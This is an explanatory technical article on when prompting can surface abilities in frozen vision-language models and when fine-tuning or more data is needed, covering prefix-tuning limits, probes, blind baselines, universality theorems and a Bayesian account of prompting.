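# When prompting can surface an ability in a frozen vision-language model, and when only fine-tuning or more data helps

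## What does it mean to elicit an ability from a frozen vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text together. Some VLMs only score how well a picture matches a phrase, while others answer questions about a picture in sentences. When a VLM answers wrongly, it may lack the necessary ability, or it may have the ability and fail to use it. Developers can change the prompt, which is whatever goes into the model alongside the image, and leave the model frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same. Or they can train the model further, perhaps on new data. Changing the prompt has a fair chance of working when the model has the ability but a poor chance when it does not, and a wrong answer alone does not show which is the case.

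### Matching models and answering models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known matching model. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. Training on about 400 million image-text pairs brought each picture's vector close to that of its caption. To classify a photograph, a user encodes phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", then picks the one whose vector best matches the image's. The words "a photo of a" are a prompt. *Learning to Prompt Your Domain for Vision-Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers replace those words with learned vectors while both encoders stay frozen. The method it proposes trains only about 80,000 values. CLIP cannot generate text, so it can only choose among phrases that the user supplies.

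VLMs that answer questions usually have three parts: a visual encoder, a projector and a language model. An influential one is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues built in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) lists the parts of LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5. Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a palace and asks what country the palace is in. The visual encoder, which comes from CLIP, takes the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels, cuts it into 576 small squares and turns each square into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The projector, a small two-layer network, then maps each vector to the length that the language model uses for words, which is 4,096 numbers in the version with about 7 billion weights. The language model receives the image vectors and the question's vectors as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one)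 at a time.

Liu and colleagues first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 samples of conversation, description and reasoning about images. The visual encoder stayed frozen in both stages, so if its vectors omit a detail, the projector and language model can't restore it. A fact such as which country a palace is in probably comes from text that the language model trained on before it received any images.

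### From written prompts to full fine-tuning

Methods for changing a VLM's behaviour differ in how far into the model they reach. The sizes below are for a language model with about 7 billion weights, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

| Method | What changes | Trained values |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Ordinary text in the input | 0 |
| In-context examples | Worked question-and-answer pairs in the input | 0 |
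| Soft prompt, 10 vectors | Learned vectors at the input | 40,960 |
| Prefix-tuning, 10 positions | Learned vectors at every layer | about 2.6 million |
| Adapter (LLaVA-1.5's projector) | A small module attached to the frozen model | about 21 million |
| LoRA, rank 8, two matrices per layer | A low-rank change to the weights | about 4.2 million |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | about 7 billion |

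Written prompts and in-context examples require no training, but they must fit within the model's maximum input length. Each picture takes up 576 of the 4,096 positions in LLaVA-1.5's input, so seven pictures nearly fill it.

A soft prompt consists of learned vectors that need not match real words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a few such vectors in front of the input and adjusted only those vectors by gradient descent, which reduces a network's error step by step. For a language model with 11 billion weights, five vectors contained 20,480 values. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, placed learned vectors at every layer as well as at the input. They argue that soft prompts are more expressive than written prompts, and prefixes more expressive still. A soft prompt can copy the vectors of any written prompt and can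 also take values that match no word. A prefix directly sets vectors at each layer that a soft prompt can only influence through the input (within limits set by the network's mathematics).

Adapters add new weights. Early adapters were small layers inserted between the layers of a language model, and Li and Liang put their size at 2 to 4 percent of the model. In VLM research, the trained module is usually the projector.

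LoRA changes a model's weight matrices by adding a learned update to them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that a layer computes $W_0x + BAx$ instead of $W_0x$. For a square matrix 4,096 wide, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers, against 16.8 million in the original. After training, a developer can permanently add $BA$ into $W_0$, which is why LoRA counts as fine-tuning even though the original weights remain on disk. According to Hu and colleagues, LoRA roughly approaches full fine-tuning as the number of trained values grows, while a growing prefix approaches a model with no room for long inputs.

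The number of trained values is a poor guide to how much training can change. The projector in the table has five times as many trained values as LoRA, but training it can only change how the image enters the language model.

### Latent and absent abilities

Eliciting an ability means getting a model to show something it can already do. A latent ability is information or a skill that the model has but does not show in its ordinary answers, while an absent ability is one it never acquired. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between fine-tuning that elicits and fine-tuning that teaches, and point out that both can start from identical scores. For example, a model that locates none of a hundred palaces correctly might need one better sentence in the prompt, or it might need many labelled photographs.

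*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) formally defines three categories of factual knowledge in language models. Knowledge of a fact is "prompt-agnostic" if the probability of the right answer exceeds a fixed threshold, set above one half, under every phrasing of the question. It is "unanswerable" if the probability falls short under every phrasing, and "prompt-sensitive" otherwise. Rewording can help only with prompt-sensitive knowledge. Nobody can try every phrasing, so in practice "unanswerable" means unanswerable with the prompts tried.

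A prompt can also raise a score by supplying the missing information. If the prompt states that the picture shows the Mukden Palace in Shenyang, China, and then asks for the country, almost any model will answer correctly, but the prompt has elicited only the ability to read. "In what country is the Mukden Palace?" supplies the building's identity but not the country, so a right answer is evidence that the model recalled where the palace is, not that it recognized the building in the picture. An instruction to name the building first and then give the country supplies neither the identity nor the country.

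### Probes and blind baselines

A probe is a simple readout, often a linear classifier, that researchers fit to a frozen model's internal vectors. If a probe can distinguish touching circles from separate ones using only the encoder's output, that output contains the information needed to do so. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports this result for two small VLMs. The information was present both before and after the projector, although the models answered poorly. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) placed probes at the encoder, the projector and the language model's output, which helps to locate where a failure begins.

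Probes need controls because a low score may only mean that the probe is too simple. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) therefore ran the same linear probes on a matched control set of images, where they scored 0.86 to 0.91. A more flexible probe gained at most 0.02. A high score may not mean that the model uses the information to produce its output. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) could read the needed visual evidence from the middle layers of three VLMs, but it had little effect on the output until the final layers.

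Even when a probe shows that an ability is latent in a model, the prompts that people have tried may not elicit it. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found that VLMs performed substantially worse than a direct readout of their visual encoders. Learning 1, 5 or 10 input vectors closed little of that gap.

A blind baseline is the model's score on the same questions with the image removed or blanked. Without one, a good score may not depend on the image at all. For example, a model that replies "China" to every question about a palace complex will often be right. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, replaced each image with a white canvas and removed every question that any of their four VLMs still answered correctly. Together with a filter for yes/no and either-or questions, this cut the set from 10,700 questions to 6,979.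 Zhou and colleagues blurred the images in twelve benchmarks step by step, and a substantial share of the models' predictions stayed the same throughout and still counted as correct.

### One wrong answer about a palace

In one test, Vo and colleagues gave a VLM a photograph of the Mukden Palace and asked which country it was in. The model answered "In Beijing", which is the wrong city and not a country, though a lenient grader might accept it because it implies China. Suppose the model had instead answered "Japan", which is clearly wrong. That failure could lie in at least four places.

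The photograph may be too poor to show what sets this palace apart, or the encoder may discard that detail. Researchers can test the first possibility with a sharper photograph and the second with a probe on the encoder's vectors. Vo and colleagues also took images that the model recognised and added blur, noise and compression until recognition failed, so they knew that lost detail had caused those failures.

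The model may also receive the visual detail without connecting it to a name. Vo and colleagues test recognition by asking whether the picture shows the Mukden Palace, then repeating the question with three false names. The model passes only if it says yes to the true name and no to the other three, which random guessing would achieve one time in sixteen. In the real case the model failed, replying that the building was the Forbidden City, so its answer of "Beijing" correctly located the palace it had mistaken this one for.

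If the model recognizes the palace but still answers wrongly, it may lack the fact. Naming the palace in the question, with the image still in place, tests this. A right answer now means that the model had the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture, while a wrong answer suggests that it lacks the fact. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found that VLMs recalled only half as much about an entity when they had to rely on its image instead of its name.

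Or the model may identify the right country but be marked wrong because of format, either by choosing the wrong multiple-choice letter or by wording the answer in a way that an automatic grader rejects. Asking again in a different format will usually reveal this. Format failures can look like a total lack of ability. In one setup that Lester and colleagues tried, mid-sized language models scored 0% on many tasks because they never produced a permitted label.

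These tests sort failures but don't prove what caused them, a limit Vo and colleagues also acknowledge for their own labels. A model may pass the name check even though its internal representation of the building lacks the detail needed to answer the next question. If the model still can't give a fact after the prompt names the palace, it may nevertheless have that fact stored.

### Why a score under one prompt is a lower bound

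If a VLM scores 60% under one prompt, and neither guessing nor the prompt supplied the answers, then the model can do at least that well and might score higher with another prompt. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) made this argument about language models that fill in blanks, in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* Given "DirectX is developed by", BERT ranked Intel first; given a phrase about who released DirectX, it ranked Microsoft first. On a benchmark of such facts, using the best single phrase for each relation raised BERT's accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining several phrases raised it to 39.6%, with no change to the model's weights. *AutoPrompt* (2020), which also treats prompting results as a lower bound on what a model knows, automated the search for prompts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured that method at 42.2% and reached 48.6%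 with soft prompts, again without changing BERT's weights.

Zhong and colleagues then questioned part of the gain, including their own. Prompts are learned from training facts, and patterns in those facts can help predict the test facts. A simple word-based classifier, trained on the same data without a language model, got 24.6% of the test facts right. Gradient descent even found soft prompts that produced correct answers from a network with random weights, which could not have contained any facts. Zhong and colleagues therefore split the benchmark by whether models without BERT's pretrained knowledge could predict a fact from the training data. Soft prompts beat handwritten ones by 34 points on the predictable facts and by about 9 points on the rest. The 9-point gain is a much better estimate of what the prompts surfaced, though it may still be too high because the controls may have missed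 some predictable facts.

All of this evidence comes from text, but the same reasoning applies to VLMs. It matters most to people who test models for dangerous abilities. A low score under one prompt is reassuring only if nobody will find a better prompt, and the users of a released model will try a great many. Anyone who obtains the weights can also fine-tune them. Donoway and colleagues note that bringing out a latent ability may take very little data and computing power, so people with few resources could do it, whereas teaching an absent one takes more of both, and the amount is easier to predict. Careful evaluators therefore try several prompts, repair format failures and often fine-tune before they report a score. This gives a tighter lower bound on the model's ability, but how far that bound is from the true ceiling is still unknown.

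## What can a learned prompt change inside a frozen transformer?

The language model in a VLM is a transformer, a network that builds its output by repeatedly mixing information between the positions of its input. Prompting doesn't change the weights that control this mixing, so some changes are out of reach of any prompt. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived the best-known limit. A learned prefix can't change how an attention layer divides its attention among the words or image patches that follow. It can only reduce all of that attention by the same factor and add a contribution of its own to the layer's output.

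Petrov and colleagues worked on language models, and most of their experiments used small networks that sort or count digits. The algebra also applies to VLMs because, as *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) describes, image vectors pass through the language model as if they were text. It is less clear how far the experimental results apply to VLMs.

### One extra term in the denominator

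A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In an attention layer, each pair of positions $i$ and $j$ has a score, $x_i^\top H x_j$. Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors at the two positions, and $H = W_Q^\top W_K$ combines two trained matrices, the query matrix and the key matrix. The layer turns the scores into weights that add up to one (this version omits a constant scaling factor):

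$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top H x_j)}{\sum_r \exp(x_i^\top H x_r)}$$

The output at position $i$ is the weighted sum $t_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$, where the value matrix $W_V$ determines what each position contributes.

Suppose the content is three image patches and, for one word of the question, the exponentials of their attention scores are 6, 3 and 1. These add up to 10, so the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Putting a learned prefix vector $s$ in front of the content doesn't change the numerators, because they depend only on the content and on $H$, but it adds the exponential of the prefix's own score to the denominator. If that term is 10, the denominator becomes 20, the prefix takes half of the attention, and the patches get 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which is still a ratio of 6 to 3 to 1.

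In general, if the prefix takes a share $a_i$ of the attention at position $i$, then

$$A'_{ij} = (1 - a_i)\,A_{ij} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t'_i = a_i W_V s + (1 - a_i)\,t_i .$$

Say the old output was (2, 0) and $W_V s$ is (0, 4). A prefix that receives half of the attention moves the output to (1, 2), and one that receives a tenth moves it to (1.8, 0.4). Every possible result lies on the line between the old output and $W_V s$. The input's content affects how far the output moves towards $W_V s$, which is the same for every input.

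Fine-tuning has no such restriction. It can change $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so that $H$ becomes $H + \Delta H$ and every pair of positions gets its own adjustment, $x_i^\top \Delta H x_j$. That could turn 6, 3 and 1 into 1, 3 and 6, making the least attended patch the most attended. Fine-tuning can also change what each patch contributes, by changing $W_V$.

The limit also applies to written prompts and soft prompts that come before the content, since a prefix can reproduce either. Petrov and colleagues tested the limit on LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and found that a prefix at the first layer left the relative attention over the content unchanged and shifted the output in a constant direction.

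Real attention layers run several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and add up the results. The equations hold in each head separately, so a prefix might take 90% of the attention in one head, nearly switching it off, and 1% in another. Even within a single layer, a prefix can therefore change how much each of the model's existing attention patterns contributes, although it can't reshape them.

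### Sorting digits with a frozen network

To see whether the limit matters in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained networks small enough to inspect. One, with a single layer and a single attention head, learned from random sequences of ten digits from 0 to 7, each followed by the same digits in ascending order. It sorted 91% of test sequences without a mistake. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but it could no longer sort in ascending order at all. A one-vector prefix trained to make it sort in descending order achieved 0% accuracy.

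The attention patterns fit the derivation. The original network attended to the smallest digits first, and fine-tuning reversed this. With the prefix, the network still attended to the smallest digits. But the equation alone doesn't guarantee a score of zero, because the frozen feed-forward layer could in principle have turned the shifted output into the right digit. The experiment shows only that training didn't produce a prefix that made this happen.

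A second network, with one layer and four heads, learned four tasks: sorting upwards, sorting downwards, adding one to every digit and adding two. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so accuracy on each was 22% to 25%, about what picking a task at random would give. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98% and lowered it to about zero on the other three. In this network, the heads already had every attention pattern the tasks required.

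Petrov and colleagues think the attention layer works out all four answers in parallel and the feed-forward layer then picks one. A constant shift in the right direction would then be enough to determine which one it picks. Their measurements support this. Without a prefix, the vectors at the last input position were unrelated to the task the network was about to perform, but with prefixes, the vectors for the same inputs formed separate clusters, one for each task.

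In the third experiment, Petrov and colleagues trained a 40-layer network on the same four tasks, then learned a ten-position prefix for each of two new tasks. Sorting the digits in ascending order and then adding one to each, which combines two skills the network had already learned, reached 93%. Replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence reached 1%. A transformer with two layers and two heads can count repeats exactly, but this requires finding matching digits, which none of the four training tasks required.

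The failure wasn't due to a shortage of trained parameters either. In a four-layer network with the same training, rank-1 LoRA learned to count repeats with 92% accuracy, while a twelve-position prefix with as many trained parameters got 0%. LoRA changed only the feed-forward layers here, not the query, key and value matrices. Changing the vectors that later attention layers compare was apparently enough to produce the attention patterns the task needs.

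These results suggest that prefix-tuning can test for latent abilities. Petrov and colleagues propose that if it fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires. But a prefix may fail for other reasons, such as too little training data or a poor starting point, so it is safer to draw conclusions from success. If a prefix works on new inputs and doesn't itself contain the answers, that is good evidence that the model already had the required skills.

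### Later layers and longer prefixes

The ratio is fixed for a layer that receives the same inputs with and without a prefix. Only the lowest layer with a prefix receives the same inputs as in the original model. Every layer above it receives vectors that the prefix has shifted, so its attention can change.

Petrov and colleagues worked out this effect for two attention layers in a row, without the feed-forward layer and other parts that normally come between them. Write $\mu$ for the first prefix's contribution, $W_V s$, and $H$ for the second layer's matrix. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ in the second layer becomes

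$$a_i a_j\,\mu^\top H\mu \;+\; a_j(1-a_i)\,t_i^\top H\mu \;+\; a_i(1-a_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j \;+\; (1-a_i)(1-a_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j .$$

The last term is the original score, scaled down. The term with $\mu^\top H t_j$ depends on the content at position $j$, so it can raise attention to some kinds of content and lower it to others.

The three-patch example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the original exponentials in the second layer are again 6, 3 and 1, and the first prefix took half of the attention everywhere. The original scores then shrink to a quarter of their size, which turns the exponentials into about 1.57, 1.32 and 1. If the $\mu^\top H t_j$ term adds 2 to the third patch's score and nothing to the others, that patch's exponential rises to 7.39. The weights become 0.15, 0.13 and 0.72, so the third patch goes from least to most attended, a change that no prefix could have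 made in the first layer.

But each new term depends on the content of only one position. A prefix can favour the same kind of patch for every word in a question, but it can't create a new rule that matches particular words with particular patches, as fine-tuning can. Only the last term compares the content of two positions, and the prefix can only shrink that term. Petrov and colleagues have no general proof for models with many layers, and they leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained transformers. They argue that the same weakness persists because the learned vectors never take part in a direct comparison between two pieces of content. The experiment on counting repeats supports this argument.

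The contribution from a longer prefix can point in more directions. With ten learned vectors, it can be any weighted mixture of ten points, and the mixture can vary with the input. But Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes received attention in nearly constant proportions whatever the input. They suspect this is because each vector has to both attract attention through $W_K$ and set the contribution's direction through $W_V$, and these two roles conflict.

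### What this means for image patches

*Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) describes the usual order of a VLM's input as system prompt, then image, then question. Under the causal mask, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a soft prompt or written instruction at the start is a prefix that both the image and the question can attend to. In the language model's first layer, this prefix can reduce the attention that a question word gives to the image as a whole, but it can't shift that attention toward the patch that contains the answer. In later layers, it can shift attention toward some kinds of patches, within the limits described above. It can't affect the visual encoder, which runs before the language model.

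If an ordinary soft prompt comes after the image, the derivation no longer covers it, as Petrov and colleagues point out. Above the input, the network computes a soft prompt's vectors from whatever those positions attended to. A soft prompt before the image can't contain anything about the image, because of the causal mask, but one after the image can. (A prefix's vectors stay fixed at every layer, so the limit holds even if they come last.)

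Suppose a soft vector stands between the three patches and the question. A question word gives the patches 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of its attention, as before. The soft vector attends to the patches separately, and training can adjust it until it gives them, for example, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 of its attention. After the first layer, its position holds mostly information from the third patch. In the second layer, the question word attends to that position and receives this information. The prompt's contribution now depends on the picture instead of being constant. The frozen weights still determine which features of a patch can attract attention, and the image positions don't change, because they come before the soft vector and can't attend to it.

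The same applies to ordinary words after an image. "What is written on the sign?" and "What does this show?" put different vectors after the image, and those vectors have different attention scores for each patch. The fixed ratio holds only for positions whose content stays the same, so it does not directly limit what rewording the question can change.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, compared positions for soft prompts in a frozen VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B. The task was to find objects in specialised pictures, such as aerial and industrial images, with ten labelled examples per set. The score was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. Across nine sets of pictures, the frozen model averaged 8.9. A soft prompt before the image raised this to 9.6, and one between the image and the question raised it to 12.4. (The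 paper's abstract gives averages of 8.4 and 10.0 for the two placements.) These are single runs, and repeating a run with a different random seed changed scores by 20% to 28%, so differences on any one set mean little. The direction was still fairly consistent, as the position between image and question was the best of six arrangements on six of the eight sets where the model could do the task at all.

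On medical images, soft prompts scored 0.0 even with the best placement, and the best LoRA setting scored 0.7. A specialised detector trained on the same ten examples reached 35.3. The paper takes this to mean that the VLM lacked the knowledge altogether. It also shows that changing the weights helps little without enough data to change them well.

### Networks that a prompt can program

Several theorems show that prompts can make a frozen transformer compute almost anything, which seems to contradict all this. Petrov and colleagues proved one of them in the same paper as the limit. With a vocabulary of three words, there are 27 ways to assign an output word to each possible input word, but only three one-word prompts, so written prompts of that length can select at most three of the 27. A single learned vector can select any of them, given a transformer built for the purpose. The vector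 encodes the output word for each input word, and the network looks up the right one.

In practice, a single learned vector can elicit more continuations from a model than a single token can. Petrov and colleagues prompted the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied one learned vector instead, they found 46,812, without trying to find them all.

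Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved a much broader result. It covers all sequence-to-sequence functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. For any permitted error, a single transformer can approximate every such function, given the right soft prompt. The proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves finitely many functions, and assigns each one its own prompt. The transformer encodes all of these functions, and the prompt selects which one it computes. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) obtained a similar result for smooth functions, with an estimate of how long the prompt must be.

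Petrov and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 and showed that a transformer with a single attention head can be enough. The 2025 survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* notes that the single-head proof for prefixes constructs the solution by hand. The proof gives no evidence that gradient descent would find such a prefix.

These proofs all use transformer weights chosen for the purpose, whereas the limit on attention holds for any weights. The most surprising result, in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026), does not depend on chosen weights. Hsu and Lai proved that for any reasonably smooth function, there is almost always a soft prompt that makes an untrained transformer with one attention layer and random weights approximate it.

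In Hsu and Lai's construction, the input is a single vector, $x$. Each soft vector stores one example of the function, an input with its correct output, and its score is high when $x$ is close to the stored input. The output is therefore an average of the stored outputs, in which the nearest examples count most. Hsu and Lai also make the prompt's scores so high that almost no attention remains for $x$. In the equations above, this means that $a$ is close to 1 and the output comes almost entirely from the term that the prompt adds. Because there is only one content vector, there is no division of attention among content positions for the prompt to preserve or change.

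So the theorem is consistent with the limit, but it doesn't describe eliciting an ability, because the prompt contains the function and the network only does the averaging. The prompt also has to grow quickly as inputs vary in more independent ways. For functions that can't change faster than a fixed rate, halving Hsu and Lai's error bound takes a prompt about four times as long if the inputs vary in two independent ways, about 64 times as long if they vary in ten, and about 2,000 times as long if they vary in twenty, and photographs vary in far more.

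Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also proved limits on prompting when the weights weren't chosen to suit the prompt. For a given one-layer transformer that meets some mild conditions, they constructed small sets of examples that it can't reproduce with a soft prompt of any length. For deeper networks, they gave conditions under which a prompt can't make two different inputs produce the same output. That would rule out most classification, but a real model may not meet those conditions.

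### How much a prompt can store

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2025) examines how many arbitrary question-and-answer pairs a prompt can make a transformer reproduce. Its results hold for any transformer, including models in everyday use. The number of pairs can grow at most in proportion to the prompt's length. However long the prompt, beyond a certain number of pairs, which depends on the model's weights and on how large the input vectors may be, the share of possible answer sets that any prompt can produce shrinks exponentially.

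The ceiling is compatible with the proofs that a prompt can approximate any function, because the two results make different assumptions. Meyer and colleagues fix the model and limit the size of the prompt vectors. The universality proofs let the model change with the accuracy required or, in Hsu and Lai's case, let the prompt vectors grow larger as the prompt gets longer. These constructions can also be impractical. Meyer and colleagues calculate that one published method for memorising examples would need a prompt more than $10^{10^{640}}$ long to store two short pairs.

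The storage limit matters much more for supplying knowledge than for eliciting it. Picking one of the four digit tasks takes two bits, which a single learned vector can easily carry. A prompt that had to contain the facts about ten thousand buildings would need to store far more, so the limit could matter there.

Written prompts have even tighter limits, according to *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats a task as a finite set of questions and answers, and a prompt as ordinary tokens placed before every question. No fixed transformer can solve every such task with written prompts of practical length. If the model fails on a task with long answers, a prompt much shorter than those answers will, with high probability, leave it failing. If the prompt is much longer than the task, the model tends to give the same answer to all questions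 that have the same length and last token. The formula for $t'_i$ suggests a possible reason, which is that a very long prompt can draw nearly all the attention away from the question. Prompts about as long as the answers avoid both problems.

These theorems describe extremes, and long instructions can still be useful. Commercial models answer many kinds of questions under system prompts thousands of words long. More practically, finding the best written prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This is another reason to treat the score under any written prompt as a lower bound.

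### Do prefixes change attention in real models?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute Petrov and colleagues' explanation for the weakness of prefixes. They argue that it fits shallow networks but not modern language models, where prefixes do change the attention pattern. As evidence, they compared last-layer attention maps from two language models, one of them the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, before and after prefix-tuning. They removed the prefix positions and rescaled the remaining attention weights to add up to one, which cancels the factor $(1-a)$. The patterns still differed considerably.

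This is consistent with the derivation because the last layer of LLaMA 2 comes after 31 others that also had prefixes, which had already changed its inputs. Petrov and colleagues had shown that a prefix in one layer can alter attention in the next. A changed ratio in the first layer would contradict the derivation, but the maps don't cover that layer. They also come from only one example in each of two datasets, so they show that attention can change but not how much it usually does.

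The reason prefixes do badly is disputed. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* attributes it to competition for attention between the prefix and the input. If the prefix takes a large share, too little is left for the input, and if it takes a small share, the prefix has little effect. In one test, the paper measured how similar a tuned model's internal vectors were to the original model's, where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.88 with 16 prefix positions, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64, compared with 0.998 for LoRA. The paper interprets these numbers as a sign that attention changed, but the constant shift added by the prefix would also lower the similarity.

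The paper's proposed remedy provides better support. It leaves the original attention output at full strength and adds a separately trained term that depends on the current position. Like a prefix, this term can't change how attention is divided over the content within any one layer. Yet with one training example per class, the modified LLaMA 2 reached 71.2% on a test of reasoning about dates, compared with 67.4% for LoRA and 21.3% for an ordinary prefix. So the fixed division of attention within each layer can't fully explain why prefixes fail. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the original output at full strength, because the new term is also more flexible than a prefix.

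In a VLM, learned vectors could face severe competition from image patches for attention. If every position had the same score, ten learned vectors in front of 576 image patches would receive less than 2% of the attention. Training can raise the vectors' scores, but this takes attention away from the image. None of the experiments in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* used images, so how this tradeoff affects a VLM is an open question.

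Prefixes can sometimes outperform fine-tuning. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) trained prefixes for Qwen2.5, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on long worked solutions to reasoning problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the prefix reached 41.92%, beating both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same examples. On competition mathematics, the prefix left accuracy at about 13%, while fine-tuning lowered it to about 10%. Gupta and colleagues suspect that their training solutions, which they capped at 4,096 tokens, were too short to teach that kind of reasoning.

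They also prove that a prefix can do some things that LoRA can't. When LoRA changes the value matrix, the layer's new contributions are still computed from the input vectors, so if the input has only five positions, those contributions can point in at most five independent directions. A prefix adds its own vectors, which can point in any direction. This is compatible with the theorem about attention ratios, which concerns how the layer weighs the content. LoRA is more flexible in changing that weighing, but a prefix can sometimes move the layer's output in directions that LoRA can't, so neither method can do everything the other can.

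Differences in training probably explain much of why *PrefixMemory-Tuning* got poor results and *ReasonCACHE* got good ones. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* used 32 prefix positions and a handful of labelled examples. *ReasonCACHE* tried up to 1,024 positions, had far more data, and could start a prefix from the model's internal vectors for worked examples. Its prefixes also used separate vectors to attract attention and to add content, which removes the conflict that Petrov and colleagues suspected. A weak result from a short, briefly trained prefix is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks an ability.

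## Can a prompt reach a task that pretraining never covered?

The limit on attention in a single layer holds whatever a network has learned. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) derives a different limit, which comes from the training data. It treats a well-trained model as a weighted mixture of predictors, one for each task in its pretraining. A prompt is evidence that shifts the weighting among these predictors. It can bring out any single task in the mixture, but it can't add a new one.

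This account is exact for an ideal predictor and works well for small networks that predict coin flips. The evidence from large language models is mixed, and applying the account to VLMs requires several more assumptions.

### How a prompt shifts the mixture

A task, in this account, is a source of sequences, such as a coin with a particular bias. Training repeatedly picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it and adjusts the network to predict each token from the earlier ones. The network never receives a label for the task, so it has to infer the task from the sequence. The predictor with the lowest possible average error is then the Bayesian mixture:

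$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\; P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)$$

The first factor is the weight on task $\tau$ after the earlier tokens, and the second is the best prediction if the task is known to be $\tau$. The weight starts at the task's share of pretraining (the prior weight) and rises or falls according to how well the task predicted each earlier token. A network with enough capacity and training should come close to this predictor with its parameters frozen. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) derives the same kind of ideal predictor for models that learn functions from examples, and compares what the model infers from the examples to a learned prompt.

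Prompting can be optimal if the target is a single task with a prior weight above zero. A long enough prompt can then put nearly all the weight on that task, and the model predicts about as well as if all the weight had been there from the start.

Genewein and colleagues describe two cases where prompting can fail. In the first, the target is a mixture of tasks, even if pretraining covered each of them. In the second, the target is substantially new, meaning that it requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the pretraining mixture. If pretraining drew coins from the whole range of biases, a coin whose exact bias never came up doesn't count as new.

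*Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor pretrained on only two coins, which land heads 20% and 70% of the time. If the target is a new coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a prompt consisting of a single head puts 78% of the weight on the 70% coin. The predictor then gives heads a 59% chance, which is almost exactly right. But further flips of the target coin fit the 70% coin much better than the 20% coin, so the weight keeps shifting and the prediction drifts to 70%.

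### One coin, then two

Now suppose that pretraining covered every bias equally. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the Bayesian prediction for heads is

$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

With no flips, the predicted probability of heads is 1/2. A prompt of one head and seven tails gives 2/10, which is right for a coin with a bias of 0.2. But eight flips are weak evidence, so one more head raises the prediction to 3/11, or about 0.27. A prompt of 199 heads and 799 tails also gives 0.2, and one more head raises it by less than 0.001.

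Genewein and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is a predictor's total log loss minus the loss of a predictor given the coin's true bias. Over 50 flips of the 0.2 coin, the formula gives an expected regret of about 1.5 without a prompt and about 0.5 with the eight-flip prompt (in natural-log units). Longer prompts with flips in the right proportion bring the regret closer to zero.

For the harder target, each sequence comes from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, each equally likely. Before the first flip, the correct probability of heads is 0.5. After ten heads, the odds are about a million to one that this is the 0.8 coin, so the correct probability is very close to 0.8. The pretrained predictor gives 11/12, or about 0.92, because its mixture also contains coins with biases of 0.9 and above.

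Prompting with extra flips can correct one of these predictions, but only by making others worse. A prompt of two heads and two tails keeps the first prediction at 0.5 and lowers the prediction after ten heads to 13/16, or 0.81. But after a single head, where the right prediction is 0.68, the predictor gives 0.57 with the prompt and would have given 0.67 without it.

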